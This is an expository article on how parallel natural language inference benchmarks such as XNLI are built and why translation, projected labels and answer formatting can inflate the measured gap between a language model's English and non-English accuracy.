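# Measuring cross-lingual reasoning gaps in instruction-tuned language models with parallel inference benchmarks

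## Inference tests and the gap between languages

In natural language inference (NLI), a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels: entailment if the premise implies the hypothesis, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if the premise does neither. Researchers have run shared tests of this kind since 2005, mostly in English.

A parallel inference benchmark gives a language model the same pairs of sentences in several languages. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. An instruction-tuned model is further trained to follow requests, so a tester can ask it to label each pair. Such models usually score highest in English. Whether this gap reflects a difference in reasoning depends on what the test demands and on every step between the sentence and the score.

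Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, paid online workers to write hypotheses for photo captions. Their instructions included an example with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field."

| Label | Hypothesis | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. | Dogs are animals, and a field is outdoors. |
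| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | The caption gives neither the dogs' age nor their purpose. |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. | The dogs cannot run and sit at the same time. |

People decide the labels by vote. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, asked workers to write one sentence that is definitely correct given the premise, one that might be correct and one that is definitely incorrect. Four other workers then labelled each pair in the test portion, and the label with a majority of the five votes became the correct answer. All five agreed on 58% of the pairs.

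Labels chosen by annotator vote allow several senses of "follows from", which Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) distinguish with small examples in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. If Tom is tall and thin, it follows by form alone that Tom is tall. Concluding that he is not overweight also requires knowing what the words mean. Many people who hear that some students managed to pass an exam conclude that some failed, though neither logic nor word meaning guarantees it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call the result of such voting "entailment by democracy". Under these labels, a model that reasons strictly can score lower than one that shares the annotators' habits. Some pairs have no settled label. If one sentence describes a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other describes a boat sinking in the Atlantic, the pair is a contradiction if both refer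 to the same sinking and neutral if they do not.

### Reasoning or reading

There are decent grounds for NLI's reputation as a test of reasoning. A hypothesis can repeat most of the words of its premise and still not follow from it, so matching words should not, in principle, be enough. The answer is one of three fixed labels, which a program can mark in any language. *Evaluating Multilingual and Code-Switched Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues, 2025) describes the task as a proxy for deep reasoning, and *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) still presents it as a test of reasoning rather than simple pattern matching.

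The English datasets were designed to test reading, though. Williams and colleagues valued NLI because, unlike translation and dialogue, it mostly avoids mixing language understanding with other hard problems. In their account, the only difficult thing a system needs is a thorough grasp of what the sentences mean. Arkoudas and Batzoglou, who come to the question from formal logic, likewise describe the deductions in NLI data as fairly shallow and very sensitive to wording. In the dog example, anyone who understands the four sentences needs only one short step to reach each label.

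*Analyzing the Effects of Reasoning Types on Cross-Lingual Transfer Performance* (K, Sathe and colleagues, 2021) allows a rough count of the kinds of reasoning that English inference pairs require. Each pair is tagged with the kinds it needs, often several. The test half, about 5,000 pairs, has 8,505 tags, of which 3,624 concern word meaning, sentence structure or factivity (whether a verb such as "know" commits the speaker to what follows it), 4,580 concern logic in a broad sense, and only 301 concern outside knowledge. Even the logic group includes coreference (working out whom or what a pronoun refers to), which most people would consider part of reading.

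The items therefore test both reading and reasoning, in proportions that depend on where one draws the line between them. The reading part complicates comparisons between languages. A person with two years of Swahili would get many of these items wrong in Swahili, but this would not show that the person cannot reason.

### The gap

A parallel test set holds the same items in several languages. Translators normally produce it from one source language, usually English, as they did for XNLI, the best-known multilingual NLI set. The makers then copy the label of each source item to its translations without asking anyone to judge the translated pairs. These copied labels are called projected labels.

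Write A(l) for a model's accuracy in language l, the share of items that it labels correctly. The gap for that language is

G(l) = A(English) − A(l).

Suppose a model labels 870 of 1,000 items correctly in English and 720 of the same 1,000 in Swahili. Then G(Swahili) = 87.0 − 72.0 = 15.0 percentage points. The gap can be defined in other ways, such as by replacing English with the best-scoring language, but this definition is the simplest and most common starting point.

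The two languages need to be tested on the same items. If the 1,000 English items were about travel and the 1,000 Swahili items were about tax law, the difference in subject alone could explain the 15-point gap. Even with the same items, the 15 points are a net difference. The model might have got 200 items wrong in Swahili that it got right in English, and 50 right in Swahili that it got wrong in English.

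### From text to score

Five steps separate a written sentence from an entry in a table of results. In Swahili, the premise about the dogs could read *Mbwa wawili wanakimbia shambani*.

1. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The single word *wanakimbia* packs together "they" (*wa-*), the present tense (*-na-*) and "run" (*-kimbia*), and nothing obliges the tokeniser to cut at those joints.
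2. The model recovers the meaning: two dogs, running, in a field.
3. It judges how that meaning relates to the meaning of the hypothesis.
4. It produces an answer, which has to name one of the labels in the wording, and sometimes the language, that the tester asked for.
5. A program reads the answer and compares it with the correct label.

Input handling consists of tokenising the text and recovering its meaning. The judgement in the middle is the inference step, which is what people usually mean by reasoning. A neural network has no clean border between understanding a sentence and drawing conclusions from it, but the division is useful for analysis because each step can fail separately.

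The last two steps can lower a model's score even when its judgement is correct. Abdaljalil and colleagues asked models to reply with "Entailment", "Contradiction" or "Neutral", cut every reply off after ten tokens and counted it as correct only if it matched the label exactly. Under this rule, a model that judges the pair correctly but replies with the Swahili word for "contradiction" gets no credit, and neither does one that uses its ten tokens on a polite opening. The risk also differs across languages. *IndicIFEval* (2026), a test of simple, checkable instructions in 14 languages of India, found that models follow them less reliably in those languages than in English.

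If every other item comes out as it did in English, three different faults can each produce the 15-point gap. One model misunderstands 225 Swahili items that it answered correctly in English and guesses at random among the three labels, so it gets about 75 right and loses 150. A second model understands every sentence but misjudges the relation in 150 cases. A third understands and judges everything as well as in English but words 150 answers in a way that the marking program cannot read. All three score 72% in Swahili, but the first needs better coverage of Swahili, the second needs better inference, and the third needs a few lines of code in the marking program. The number of lost points also need not equal the number of faults, because a misunderstood item still has a one-in-three chance of being marked correct, while an unreadable answer has none.

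Researchers know about this ambiguity, and some design their studies to remove part of it. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026), a question-answering study, changed only the language of the passage and kept the question and answer in English. The resulting gap therefore excludes any difficulty in producing Swahili answers, but it still combines the effects of tokenisation, understanding and reasoning.

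Studies disagree about which step causes most of the gap. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, divide the process into understanding, reasoning and generating an answer, and they trace most of the gap on mathematics and science questions to understanding. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), which uses questions that require facts from two documents, attributes the drop mainly to reasoning. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the second study contrasts reasoning with errors in translating the final answer, and the wrong facts it counts as reasoning failures could also come from a model misreading a document. Neither study tested NLI.

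### From fine-tuned encoders to prompted models

What the gap measures has changed along with the models. From about 2018 to 2022, most multilingual NLI tests used encoders, which turn a text into a list of numbers representing its content and do not write replies. Multilingual BERT, for example, was trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. Researchers then fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on about 390,000 labelled English NLI pairs, with a small classifier on top to choose among the three labels. They then tested it in French or Urdu, where it had seen no labelled pairs.

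Hu, Ruder and colleagues (2020) call this set-up zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in *XTREME*, a benchmark of nine tasks. Its successor, *XTREME-R* (2021), explains that models may be pretrained on any multilingual data but fine-tuned only on English. The gap therefore showed fairly clearly how much of a skill learned from English examples failed to carry over to another language. On XNLI, the average gap that Hu and colleagues measured was 16.5 points for multilingual BERT and 10.2 for XLM-R, a similar encoder trained on far more text. These figures are now dated, but the set-up had the advantage that the classifier always returned one of the three labels, so an answer could not be misread because of its wording.

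Instruction-tuned models do not need the separate English training. The tester writes a prompt containing the two sentences and scores the model's answer. The result therefore depends partly on the prompt, and *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* reports that there is still no clear consensus on how best to prompt a model for NLI. A more serious problem for interpreting the gap is that outsiders often do not know what data the model was trained on. Da Silva and Eicher point out that nobody outside the company can audit a proprietary training set. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) raises the possibility that prompted models were accidentally exposed to the training pairs in Bowman and colleagues' dataset.

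It is uncertain how much this affects scores. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) trained two models for *Lost in Inference* so that they could search the training text, and found that overlap with English NLI test sets barely raised scores. This is somewhat reassuring, but neither model was instruction-tuned, and the finding does not cover translated test sets. If a developer has added thousands of English NLI examples to the tuning data, the gap partly measures transfer, as it did in 2020. If the developer has also added translated examples, the gap may shrink without any general improvement in the model's command of those languages. A ten-point gap measures something different in an encoder than in a prompted model, so a chart that joins the two with a line would not show progress in any one thing.

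The change also reduced the available evidence. Madaan and colleagues reported in late 2024 that GPT-3 was the only large language model whose release paper had included an NLI score. Much of the recent work on gaps between languages uses mathematics or question answering instead, and applying its results to inference requires some care.

### Resources and translation

Studies of the gap usually divide languages into high-resource and low-resource ones, according to how much digital text and data they have. The division is usually based on Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020). *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* sorts languages into six classes by the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages, which stand in for ordinary text. The top class holds seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese. The bottom class holds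 2,191, or 88% of the languages classified, with practically no data of either kind. The number of speakers is a poor guide to a language's class. The paper compares two national languages with 29 million and 18 million native speakers, of which one has two million Wikipedia articles and the other 5,500.

The terms are used more loosely in practice than the scheme suggests. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers, found little agreement on what makes a language low-resource. The label also explains gaps only on average. Across the 16 target languages in da Silva and Eicher's study, scarcer resources tended to go with larger gaps, yet Swahili had a smaller gap than Portuguese, which is two classes higher. In the mathematics tests of Kang and colleagues, Swahili came last of ten languages by a wide margin. Differences in models and tasks could easily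 produce that contrast, which is a reason to name both when quoting a gap for a language.

In most parallel test sets, only the English is original text, meaning text written in the language in which it is read, and the other versions are translations. When G(l) compares English with Swahili on such a set, the two texts therefore differ both in language and in whether they were translated. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) chose translation for *XNLI* because it keeps the items as similar as possible across languages, and they acknowledged that a translated set misses cultural differences between speakers.

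Translation quality also tends to be higher for high-resource languages. *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* (2021) warns that these languages may only appear to do better because machines translate them better. The warning concerned training data, but it applies equally to any machine-translated test set.

There is little evidence from items originally written in languages other than English. *CulturALL* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks with local content in 14 languages, compared such items with their English translations and found that models scored lower on the English versions. Its questions depend on local culture, which translation can easily blur, so the result may not extend to NLI. Still, it shows that English can lose its usual lead when the English items are the translations.

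## How parallel test sets are built

Most parallel inference sets descend from XNLI, which followed a smaller set by Agić and Schluter (2017). For *Baselines and Test Data for Cross-Lingual Inference*, they had people translate the first 1,332 pairs of Bowman and colleagues' English test set into Arabic, French, Russian and Spanish. They copied the English labels, and their annotators then checked that the labels still held. A year later, Conneau and colleagues built XNLI in the same way, with 7,500 pairs translated into 14 languages, but checked the copied labels only on a small sample.

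### One item through XNLI

Williams and colleagues had kept the test portion of their English dataset, MultiNLI, private, so Conneau and colleagues needed new English sentences for XNLI. They drew 250 premises from each of MultiNLI's ten sources. Nine are collections of American English, including face-to-face conversations, phone calls, fundraising letters, travel guides and the report of the 9/11 Commission, and the tenth is a 1922 novel. One premise from the face-to-face conversations is "You don't have to stay there."

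The choice of premises can affect the gap even before translation begins, because American material is harder to translate into some languages than others. *Myanmar XNLI* (Htet and Dras, 2025) describes how volunteers translated the whole set into Burmese. Some took "Indians" to mean people from India where the sentence could well mean Native Americans, and one translated "the whole nine yards" word for word. Taking a sentence out of a conversation also removes its context. In the example, it is unclear who is talking to whom, so a translator working into French or Burmese has to guess which word for "you" suits the listener.

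A crowdworker then wrote three hypotheses for the premise, one for each label:

- Entailment: "You can leave."
- Neutral: "You can go home if you want to."
- Contradiction: "You need to stay in that exact spot!"

The 2,500 premises produced 7,500 pairs, with 2,490 for development (choosing a model's settings) and 5,010 for testing. Four more workers then labelled each pair, as in MultiNLI.

The XNLI paper describes a different way of choosing the correct label from the one used in the released data. Conneau and colleagues describe the correct answer as the majority vote. They report that 93% of pairs had at least three matching votes out of five, and that they kept the other 7% with a special mark. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) points out that the released files use the label of the person who wrote the hypothesis, so the four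 extra votes don't affect scoring. The label counts support this. Exactly a third of XNLI's pairs have each label, as expected if every writer's three labels were kept. Voting upsets that balance. In MultiNLI, which uses the majority label, always giving the most common answer scores 36.5% on one half of the test data and 35.6% on the other.

In MultiNLI, the voters overruled the writer on 5.6% of pairs and reached no majority on another 1.8%. If XNLI is similar, around 7% of its answers lack majority support. The example shows how this can happen, since someone who thinks "You can leave" follows from the premise could reasonably say the same of the neutral hypothesis, "You can go home if you want to." These items have the same doubtful answer in every language, so they do not create a gap by themselves. They probably shrink it a little, because a model that classifies the pair correctly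 is marked wrong, while a model that guesses is still marked right a third of the time.

Professionals hired through a commercial platform then translated the sentences into 14 languages (Arabic, Bulgarian, Chinese, French, German, Greek, Hindi, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Thai, Turkish, Urdu and Vietnamese). Translation is the most obvious step at which differences between languages can enter, because each language has different translators and grammars vary in how well they can reproduce what the English leaves unspecified. The translators worked on premises and hypotheses separately so that the premise could not influence the translation of the hypothesis.

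In French, the example premise became *Vous n'avez pas à rester là*, with the polite or plural "you". The entailed hypothesis became *Tu peux partir*, with the familiar singular, while the other two hypotheses use *vous*. Each sentence is a fair translation on its own, but together the premise and the entailed hypothesis seem to address different people.

The Burmese version that Htet and Dras print has the same switch from a polite to a familiar "you". In its premise, the listener also now has no need to stay *here*, while in the hypothesis labelled a contradiction, the listener must stay in *that* exact spot. Both could be true if "here" and "that spot" are different places, so a careful Burmese reader might call the pair neutral.

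Finally, the team gave each translation the label of its English original, which brought XNLI to 112,500 labelled pairs in 15 languages. A mistake in an English label affects every language alike, but if translation into Burmese makes a label wrong, the error lowers only the Burmese score and widens the measured gap.

### Why teams translate

Apart from keeping the items alike, Conneau and colleagues had practical reasons for translating. Writers in different countries might understand "write a sentence that might be correct" slightly differently, which would add an unwanted difference between languages. Translation also let the team rely on English crowdworkers they already trusted, instead of training a new group for each language. Because the items match, a tester can pair, for example, an Arabic premise with a Bulgarian hypothesis. Across all the languages, that gives more than 1.5 million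 combinations, which the XNLI team left for others to use.

Later teams mostly accepted this reasoning and added practical difficulty as a further reason. In *IndicXNLI*, Aggarwal, Gupta and Kunchukuttan (2022) say that having native speakers write the items from scratch would be ideal but is impractical in most situations. They thought that even finding fluent bilinguals to translate 10,000 sentences into each of 11 Indian languages would be very hard, so they used machine translation.

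Finding translators may be harder than paying them. For example, translating 1,020 XNLI samples for *IrokoBench*, a group of tests for African languages, cost about $550 in South Africa and $356 in Nigeria (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024). At those rates, translating all 7,500 pairs would cost very roughly $2,600 to $4,000 per language, which many research budgets could cover.

### The sets that followed

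Several teams have since reused XNLI's items but changed how they translate them. *AmericasNLI* (Ebrahimi, Mager and colleagues, 2021) covered ten Indigenous languages of the Americas, from the Quechuan languages, with at least eight million speakers, to Bribri, with about 7,000. Adelani and colleagues made an inference test called AfriXNLI. *XNLIeu* (Heredia, Etxaniz and colleagues, 2024) added Basque. *XNLI 2.0* (Upadhyay and Upadhya, 2023) retranslated the items into the existing 14 languages without adding any.

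| Set | Languages | Translated from | Translator | Check | Test pairs per language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Conneau and colleagues | 14 | English | Professionals | New labels for a small French sample | 5,010 |
| AmericasNLI, Ebrahimi and colleagues | 10 | Spanish | People who know Spanish and the target language | Uniform spelling in some languages | 738 to 750 |
| IndicXNLI, Aggarwal and colleagues | 11 | English | Machine | Two people per language rated 100 sentences | 5,010 |
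| XNLI 2.0, Upadhyay and Upadhya | 14 | English | Machine | None described | 5,010 |
| AfriXNLI, Adelani and colleagues | 15 | English, or French for three languages | Professionals | Coordinators corrected poor translations | 600 |
| XNLIeu, Heredia and colleagues | 1 | English | Machine, then professional editors | The team inspected samples of the editing | 5,010 |
| Myanmar XNLI, Htet and Dras | 1 | English | Volunteers | More fluent bilinguals revised and rated the sentences | 5,010 |

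#### Source language

Ebrahimi and colleagues translated from XNLI's Spanish version, itself a translation from English, because it is easier to find people who can translate into an Indigenous language from Spanish than from English. One English premise reads "And he said, Mama, I'm home", and its entailed hypothesis says that he told his mom he had gotten home. English speakers say "I'm home" when they arrive. The Spanish *estoy en casa* only states that he is in the house, while the Spanish hypothesis still says that he had arrived. The Southern Quechua premise follows the Spanish, with *wasipim kachkani*, "I am in the house". Any sensible reader would still accept the entailment, but it is slightly weaker, and the translations into all ten languages started from this weaker Spanish version.

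AfriXNLI's translators worked from French for Ewe, Lingala and Wolof, and from English for the other 12 languages. Those working from French came from French-speaking parts of Africa, and many could consult the English when the French was unclear. If a model does worse in Wolof than in Hausa, the additional step through French is one of several possible reasons, and the scores alone cannot show how much it matters.

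#### Choice of items

Some AmericasNLI translators reported that speakers often switch to Spanish when they discuss certain topics. To keep Spanish words out of the test, Ebrahimi and colleagues used only the face-to-face, telephone and letters sources, which they judged easier to translate. AfriXNLI has 60 test pairs from each of the ten sources.

The English score for these smaller sets has to come from the same items, because XNLI's sources differ in difficulty. An early English model that Williams and colleagues tested got 67.9% of pairs right on magazine articles and 74.8% on government documents. It averaged 72.7% on the three sources used in AmericasNLI, close to its 72.2% overall, so the choice of sources may not distort the comparison much. But the selection also favoured sentences that translate well, and the English scores don't show how much that raises scores in Quechua or Bribri.

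#### Translators' rules

Large translation projects need written rules, and one rule can affect hundreds of items. Burmese sentences often omit past tense and the gender of pronouns. Htet and Dras's team kept both when the English was formal and left them out when it was conversational. This makes the Burmese natural, but when an answer depends on when something happened, a conversational sentence may no longer contain the information needed to answer.

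Names were also a problem. The volunteers at first spelled English names in Burmese script however they chose, so the same person's name could be spelled differently in the premise and the hypothesis. The team later decided to keep unfamiliar names in English, which makes the spellings match but puts Latin letters in a Burmese test.

#### Checks

The checks vary in thoroughness and in what they can detect. Aggarwal and colleagues asked two bilinguals per language to rate 100 test sentences, and the average rating was above 0.85 out of 1 in every language. They present this as support for both the translations and the copied labels. The ratings show that the machine usually translated well, at least in the roughly 1.5% of test sentences that people rated. They are much weaker evidence for the labels, which depend on how two sentences relate. *Tu peux partir* would deserve full marks as a translation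 of "You can leave", even if it changed how the sentence relates to the other one in its pair.

AfriXNLI's coordinators reviewed the translations and corrected the poor ones before the translators were paid. The team also ran a program that estimates translation quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Most sentences scored between 0.7 and 1, but Lingala, Twi and Wolof averaged around 0.5. The program was built on a model that had not learned these three languages, so Adelani and colleagues did not rely on the low scores.

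Revising the Burmese translations narrowed the gap between a model's English and Burmese scores from 13.4 points to 11.5. Many of the first translators used English mainly for academic reading. In a second round, eight bilingual volunteers and two freelancers, most of whom had studied or worked in English-speaking countries, revised all 10,000 sentences. They rated their own final versions as perfect in 52% of cases and as unnatural but correct in another 40%. About 3% remained misleading or incomprehensible, in some cases because the English was already a meaningless fragment. Htet and Dras fine-tuned mDeBERTa, a multilingual encoder, on English pairs and tested the same model on both Burmese versions. It scored 87.2% in English, 73.9% on the first Burmese version and 75.7% on the revised one.

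#### Machine or human translation

Heredia and colleagues released two versions of their Basque test, a raw machine translation and the same translation edited by professionals. The largest version of XLM-R, fine-tuned on English pairs, scored 75.4% on the raw version and 81.1% on the edited one. Its English score is the same in both comparisons, so editing alone narrows the gap between English and Basque by 5.7 points. Some errors in the raw version were serious, such as a sentence that said the speaker did not live off campus when the original said the speaker did. Three models prompted without fine-tuning gained less from the editing, between 1.4 and 3.1 points, but they scored only about 50% on either version.

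Upadhyay and Upadhya found what they considered many mistranslations in XNLI's human-translated test sets, so for XNLI 2.0 they replaced those sets with Google Translate output. They fine-tuned a smaller XLM-R on English pairs and used it to compare the old and new versions.

| Language | Original XNLI (%) | XNLI 2.0 (%) | Original gap | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83.7 | 83.7 | | |
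| French | 76.8 | 78.7 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| Hindi | 68.6 | 75.1 | 15.1 | 8.6 |
| Swahili | 65.0 | 68.7 | 18.7 | 15.0 |
| Urdu | 65.0 | 73.7 | 18.7 | 10.0 |

The average gap across all 14 languages fell from about 11 points to under 8. Swahili and Urdu look equally hard for the model on the original test, but they are five points apart on the new one.

Upadhyay and Upadhya credit better translation, which plausibly explains at least part of the change. A cheap commercial service may well have produced translations of uneven quality in 2018, particularly in Urdu and Hindi, where the scores moved most. But they describe no human check of the new versions, and a machine translation can be easier for a model without being more accurate, for instance if it follows the English wording more closely. When Artetxe and colleagues translated a Spanish test into English, XLM-R scored slightly higher on the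 machine translation (78.5%) than on the professional one (77.5%).

The effect also differs by language. Agić and Schluter found that machine-translated tests gave lower scores than human-translated ones, by about one point in French and Spanish but seven in Arabic. Machine translation has improved much since 2017, so the exact figures no longer apply, but a single translation method can still make some languages look harder than others. Human translation does not guarantee comparable scores either. The Basque editors and the original Urdu translators were all professionals, but their work seems to have moved scores in opposite directions.

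### Items written in the language itself

A native item avoids translation. Heredia and colleagues also made a small test of this kind, starting from 5,000 sentences in recent Basque news, which they chose so that the models could not have seen them in training. They picked 207 sentences as premises and had native speakers write one hypothesis per label, giving 621 pairs. The topics differ from those in the translated set, with "in Basque" and "from Bilbao" among the most frequent expressions only in the new one.

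The scores also changed, but the reason is unclear. The large XLM-R fell from 81.1% on the edited translation to 73.8% on the native set, while Latxa, a model adapted to Basque and tested by prompting, rose from 50.9% to 53.3%. Heredia and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned models had relied on superficial clues in XNLI that the native set's writers were told to avoid. They also mention the native set's local subject matter. The two tests share no items, so either explanation could be right. The native set also has no English version, so nobody can use it to calculate a cross-lingual gap.

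*SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) is designed to keep local content while allowing a comparison with English. Its 2,160 items are about the cultures of eight Southeast Asian countries, and each item appears in English and in one language of the country concerned. In one example, Dan buys a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall, and the hypothesis is that he bought a bedding item. The answer is contradiction, because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian.

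Native speakers did not write most of the benchmark, although the team calls it native. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drafted the hypotheses and the premises in both languages from Wikipedia topics that annotators had screened. Then 27 annotators from the eight countries reviewed and revised the drafts, changing 8.9% of the labels. The content is certainly more local than XNLI's, but it is less certain that the sentences read like something a Thai or Filipino writer would have produced unprompted.

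With this design, a tester can compare Thai with English on the same items but cannot compare Thai with Vietnamese, because the Thai items are about Thailand and the Vietnamese items are about Vietnam. If a model scores lower in Thai than in Vietnamese, its Thai may be weaker, or the Thai items may require more obscure knowledge. XNLI uses the same questions in every language, so testers can compare any two languages, but for most languages the questions are about another country.

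Even the comparison with English needs care. On the easier part of SEA-NLI, 17 models averaged 84.1 in English and 81.9 in the local languages, using a score similar to accuracy. On the harder part, they averaged 70.9 and 70.3. These gaps are small, but the team had removed items that a simple classifier could solve from the English words alone or that an English inference model answered correctly. Removing items that are easy in English should lower the English scores more than the others, so the selection probably explains some of the narrowing.

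Artetxe and colleagues tried another compromise by reversing the direction of translation. They took premises from five Spanish websites, including a newspaper, a celebrity magazine and a literature blog, and had native speakers write 2,490 pairs, which professionals then translated into English. A tester can use this parallel set to see whether models still do better in English when it no longer has the advantage of being the original text. The set still favours one language, and its subjects come from the Spanish web, but together with XNLI it allows a comparison in each direction.

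For future benchmarks, they recommend writing original items in every language, or writing them in a language other than English and translating from there. They advise teams that must start from English to translate whole documents instead of isolated sentences. Translating whole documents would be the easiest option to adopt. A translator who saw "You don't have to stay there" next to "You can leave" would presumably have used the same French word for "you" in both, although the premise might then influence the translation of the hypothesis, which the XNLI team wanted to prevent.

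## When translation makes the label wrong

A projected label is valid only if the translated premise and hypothesis have the same relation as the English originals. Conneau and colleagues found an XNLI pair whose relation changed in translation. In English, the premise that someone is standing entails the hypothesis that the person is upright. The Chinese translator wrote "sitting upright" in the hypothesis, which turned the entailment into a contradiction. A model that correctly labels the Chinese pair a contradiction is therefore marked wrong.

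The XNLI team had trouble finding a pair whose label had become wrong in translation, and took this as a sign that there were few. To check, they asked two bilingual annotators to label 100 pairs each in English and in French, using separate pairs so that nobody saw the English original of a French item. The annotators chose the existing label for 85% of the English pairs and 83% of the French ones. This suggests that translation into French made few labels wrong, although a difference of five points could easily go undetected in samples of this size. The check did not cover the other 13 languages, and French is presumably one of the easier languages to translate English into.

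### New labels for Hindi and Urdu

Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi repeated the check with Hindi and Urdu in *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning* (2024). Native speakers labelled 200 random XNLI pairs in each language and another 200 in English. Two people labelled each pair independently, and a third resolved any disagreement that remained after a review. The team then did the same with English pairs that Google Translate had translated into Hindi and Urdu.

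| Text | Existing labels that the annotators also chose |
|---|---|
| English original | 90.5% |
| Hindi, human translation | 66.5% |
| Hindi, machine translation | 80% |
| Urdu, human translation | 60% |
| Urdu, machine translation | 71% |

Some mistakes in the human translations are obvious. One English premise reads "That was, that was a pretty scary day", and its hypothesis, "It was a relaxing day", is labeled a contradiction. The Urdu translator translated "pretty scary" as *khoobsoorat*, which means "beautiful", and a beautiful day may well be relaxing. The model answered neutral, which is a sensible reading of the Urdu but counts as an error.

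In a Hindi pair, a man says that he will call back in about an hour. The English hypothesis is that he said they were done speaking, which is again a contradiction. The translator dropped the word "done", so the Hindi hypothesis is that he said they were speaking, and the model answered entailment.

The correct answer often depends on small words like "done", and newer translation systems still mishandle them. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes cases where leading language models weakened "except", "not" or "least" when translating science questions. The translations were generally fluent, so someone who read only the translation might not notice the error.

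### How wrong labels create a gap

A short calculation shows how much damage invalid labels could do. Let *a* be the share of items that a model judges correctly, given the sentences actually in front of it, and let *q* be the share of labels that are valid for those sentences. The model gets a point in two situations:

- Its judgement and the label are both correct. This happens on a share *aq* of the items.
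- Its judgement and the label are both wrong, and they happen to be the same. Both are wrong on a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*) of the items. Once the correct answer is out, two labels remain, so if errors are spread evenly, the two match half the time.

Adding these gives

measured accuracy = *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)/2.

If the annotators' figures are taken as the shares of valid labels, *q* is 0.905 in English and 0.665 in Hindi. A model that judges 90% of items correctly in both languages would then have a measured accuracy of 81.9% in English and 61.5% in Hindi. It would appear to be 20 points worse in Hindi, although its ability is the same.

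For a model with equal ability in both languages, the formula simplifies to

G(l) = (3*a* − 1)/2 × (*q*(English) − *q*(l)).

Each percentage point of labels that translation makes invalid adds 0.85 points to the gap at *a* = 0.9, 0.4 points at *a* = 0.6, and nothing for a model that guesses at random. The same faulty test set therefore produces a larger false gap as models improve.

### Checking the annotators

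The formula can also be used to check the annotators' figures. Even a perfect model can score no more than *q*, because it is marked wrong on every item with an invalid label. If only 66.5% of the Hindi labels were valid, no model should score higher than that. Yet the XLM-R that Agrawal and colleagues fine-tuned on English pairs scored 77.2% in Hindi. In Urdu it scored 74.0%, although the annotators' figure was 60%. Sampling error from drawing 200 pairs is too small to explain these gaps, since it is about 6.5 points either way for the Hindi figure.

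Two explanations are probably both true to some extent. The first is that the annotators made many mistakes themselves, so more of the labels are valid than their answers suggest. The second is that the model's errors are not spread evenly. Conneau and colleagues found that a word for "no", "not" or "never" was among the two strongest signs of a contradiction in every XNLI language. A model that relies on such words will often predict the copied label even where a mistranslated premise has made it wrong.

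Agrawal and colleagues found that annotators agreed less on the Hindi and Urdu labels than on the English ones. Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two people agree beyond chance, was 0.64 for English, 0.43 for Hindi and 0.37 for Urdu, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. In most disagreements, only one of the two annotators chose neutral. When a hypothesis added a detail that the premise did not state, a stricter annotator called it neutral and a more lenient one called it entailment. Poor translations can also cause disagreement, so a low kappa may not be due to the annotators alone.

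Agreement with XNLI's English labels varies with who does the labelling. Htet and Dras asked four bilingual people to label XNLI pairs in English and Burmese. On the English pairs, the four annotators matched the dataset's labels 67% to 77% of the time, well below the rates in the two other studies, which used labels from the same dataset.

| Study | English labels matched | Labels matched in the other language | Difference |
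|---|---|---|---|
| Conneau and colleagues, French | 85% | 83% | 2 |
| Htet and Dras, Burmese | 71.25% | 63.25% | 8 |
| Agrawal and colleagues, Hindi | 90.5% | 66.5% | 24 |
| Agrawal and colleagues, Urdu | 90.5% | 60% | 30.5 |

The Burmese rate on its own looks even worse than the Hindi one, but the same four annotators also did poorly in English, and each scored only 7 to 10 points lower in Burmese. Subtracting each annotator's English rate removes much of the effect of that person's carelessness or strictness, so the difference is much more informative than the rate in one language. The difference is still large in Hindi and Urdu. Some of it could come from differences between groups of annotators, but strictness alone is unlikely to produce 24 points.

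*OCNLI* (2020), which introduced an inference dataset written in Chinese, used another control. It mixed 200 translated XNLI pairs with 200 of its own and had the same group of students label all 400. The students' majority label matched the existing one for 84% of the OCNLI pairs but only 67% of the XNLI pairs. They also marked 22 XNLI pairs as incomprehensible, compared with 4 OCNLI pairs.

Translation errors probably don't account for all 17 points. For 8.5% of the XNLI pairs, most students chose "unrelated", a label XNLI doesn't have, and the XNLI writers may have meant some of these pairs as neutral. Also, students at Chinese universities had chosen the labels of the Chinese-written pairs in an earlier vote, and they probably judge such pairs much as the new group does.

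#### Sorting the disagreements

Having someone examine each disagreement is a simple way to find out which label is right. For *skLEP* (2025), a set of Slovak language tests, a native speaker relabelled 100 inference pairs that had been machine-translated from English. The new labels differed from the old ones in 26 cases, and a second person then looked for the cause.

| Cause of the disagreement | Pairs |
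|---|---|
| The new annotator was wrong | 15 |
| The English label was already wrong | 6 |
| The translation had changed the answer | 5 |

The annotator matched 74% of the labels, but by this count 89% were valid, and translation had invalidated only 5%. In the formula, with *a* = 0.9, those five points would create a gap of about four points. One of the translation errors, which also appeared in the Burmese set, changed "the Indian population" to the population of India.

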